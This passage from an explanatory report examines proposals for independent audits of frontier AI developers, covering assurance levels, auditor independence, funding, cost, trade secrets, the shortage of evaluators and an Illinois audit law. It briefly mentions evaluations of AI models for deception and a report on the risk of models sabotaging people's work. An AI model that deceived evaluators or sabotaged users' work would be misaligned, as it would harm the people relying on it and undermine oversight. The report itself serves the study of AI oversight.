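Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They acknowledge that a level 2 auditor still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. Neither level would therefore satisfy someone who suspects a developer of fraud, although a level 2 audit should catch carelessness and some selective reporting. They also acknowledge that the cost figures are loose guesses.

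Their safeguards for independence go beyond the Illinois rules. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and people who move between auditing and the AI industry should wait before working on the other side. An auditing firm should not depend heavily on one client. Other fields typically limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but that may be impractical with so few frontier developers to audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. A non-profit body whose standards need government approval would inspect the auditors, as the PCAOB does in accounting.

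Brundage and colleagues do not think it is enough to make the fee independent of the result, as Illinois does, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. They list several other sources of money:

- insurers
- a pool run by a regulator
- business customers in high-stakes fields
- a levy on the industry

The proposal describes insurers and regulators as particularly promising funders of audits. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it has a reason to want accurate audits. However, some insurers have begun trying to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and an insurer that does not cover a risk has little reason to pay for an audit of it. The proposal does not recommend a funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but at level 3 it requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

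Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI, so they could benefit if governments adopted it. They also have more direct experience than most people of what developers will and won't show an outsider.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Papakonstantinou and colleagues made a more commercial case for independent certification in July 2026. They argue that AI has a "lemons" problem, in which a developer that pays for safety teams and testing cannot charge more for its product because buyers cannot tell that it is safer. Internal safeguards can also disappear with little notice to outsiders. Meta, for instance, has disbanded its responsible AI team. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their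 own ability to assess AI risks as good. The sample is small, and the survey does not show that investors would act on a certificate.

One proposal is for the certificate to cover what happens to people once a system is in use, instead of how a model scores on tests before release. That could put some of the evidence outside the developer's control. If a hospital uses an AI system to read scans, the hospital holds the records of which patients were misdiagnosed. But the hospital may also want its purchase to look like a success, and these results arrive too late to inform the decision on whether to release the system.

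A $1 million audit would cost any company that Illinois covers at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Cost is the usual objection to independent assessment, and it helped to halt outside checks on American defence contractors, but it is a weak objection for companies this large. For a start-up with $2 million in revenue, even the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates would cost 15% of a year's revenue, so it makes sense for a law to exempt small companies unless their products are unusually dangerous.

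Developers also have secrets to protect, since an auditor might leak a model's weights or carry one company's methods to the next client. Companies considering a merger handle similar problems with "clean teams", who see confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as dividing the most sensitive material among several auditors. Double-blind testing of the kind Google tried in August could protect both sides during a model test, but it does not help an auditor who needs to read minutes or interview staff.

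The shortage of auditors is harder to solve quickly. At the end of 2025, the specialist organisations that evaluated frontier AI for safety probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If a government required deep audits of every developer at once, many audits would probably be superficial. Illinois has made this less likely by limiting its rule to a few large companies and giving them until 2028. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academic researchers to do some of the auditing, and protecting auditors from lawsuits over findings they reach in good faith.

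### What outside evaluators can see today

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in December 2025 had the same access to a model as an ordinary customer. They could send it questions and read the answers but could not see its weights or the company's internal records. A few government institutes had tested deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and internal company documents. Evaluations were usually one-off, and companies often changed a system afterwards without letting anyone reassess it.

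System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, do not reliably show what outside evaluators saw. Some mention outside testing only in general terms or do not name the evaluator, and many omit details of the method. Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, although OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. Evaluators also take part at the developer's invitation, so they could lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report.

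Some reviews have gone deeper. When Anthropic published a report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, METR examined the company's reasoning and evidence. METR also saw an unredacted version of a related document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits to reach their level 1. However, METR's 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. An evaluator that relies on the company for transcripts can judge what it receives much better than what is missing.

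None of the AI rules described here requires hardware-backed evidence. Brundage and colleagues call for hardware attestation only at level 4. In January 2026 they considered that level infeasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. At level 2, they would compare statistical "signatures" of the audited model and the one customers use. This method needs no special chips, but researchers do not yet understand its limits well.

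In 2028, an Illinois auditor could ask a developer for attested test results. But the law gives the auditor a right to see materials, and probably not to make the developer rerun its tests on protected hardware. If the developer refused, the auditor could record in its report what kind of evidence it had relied on, and the developer could hire another auditor the following year.
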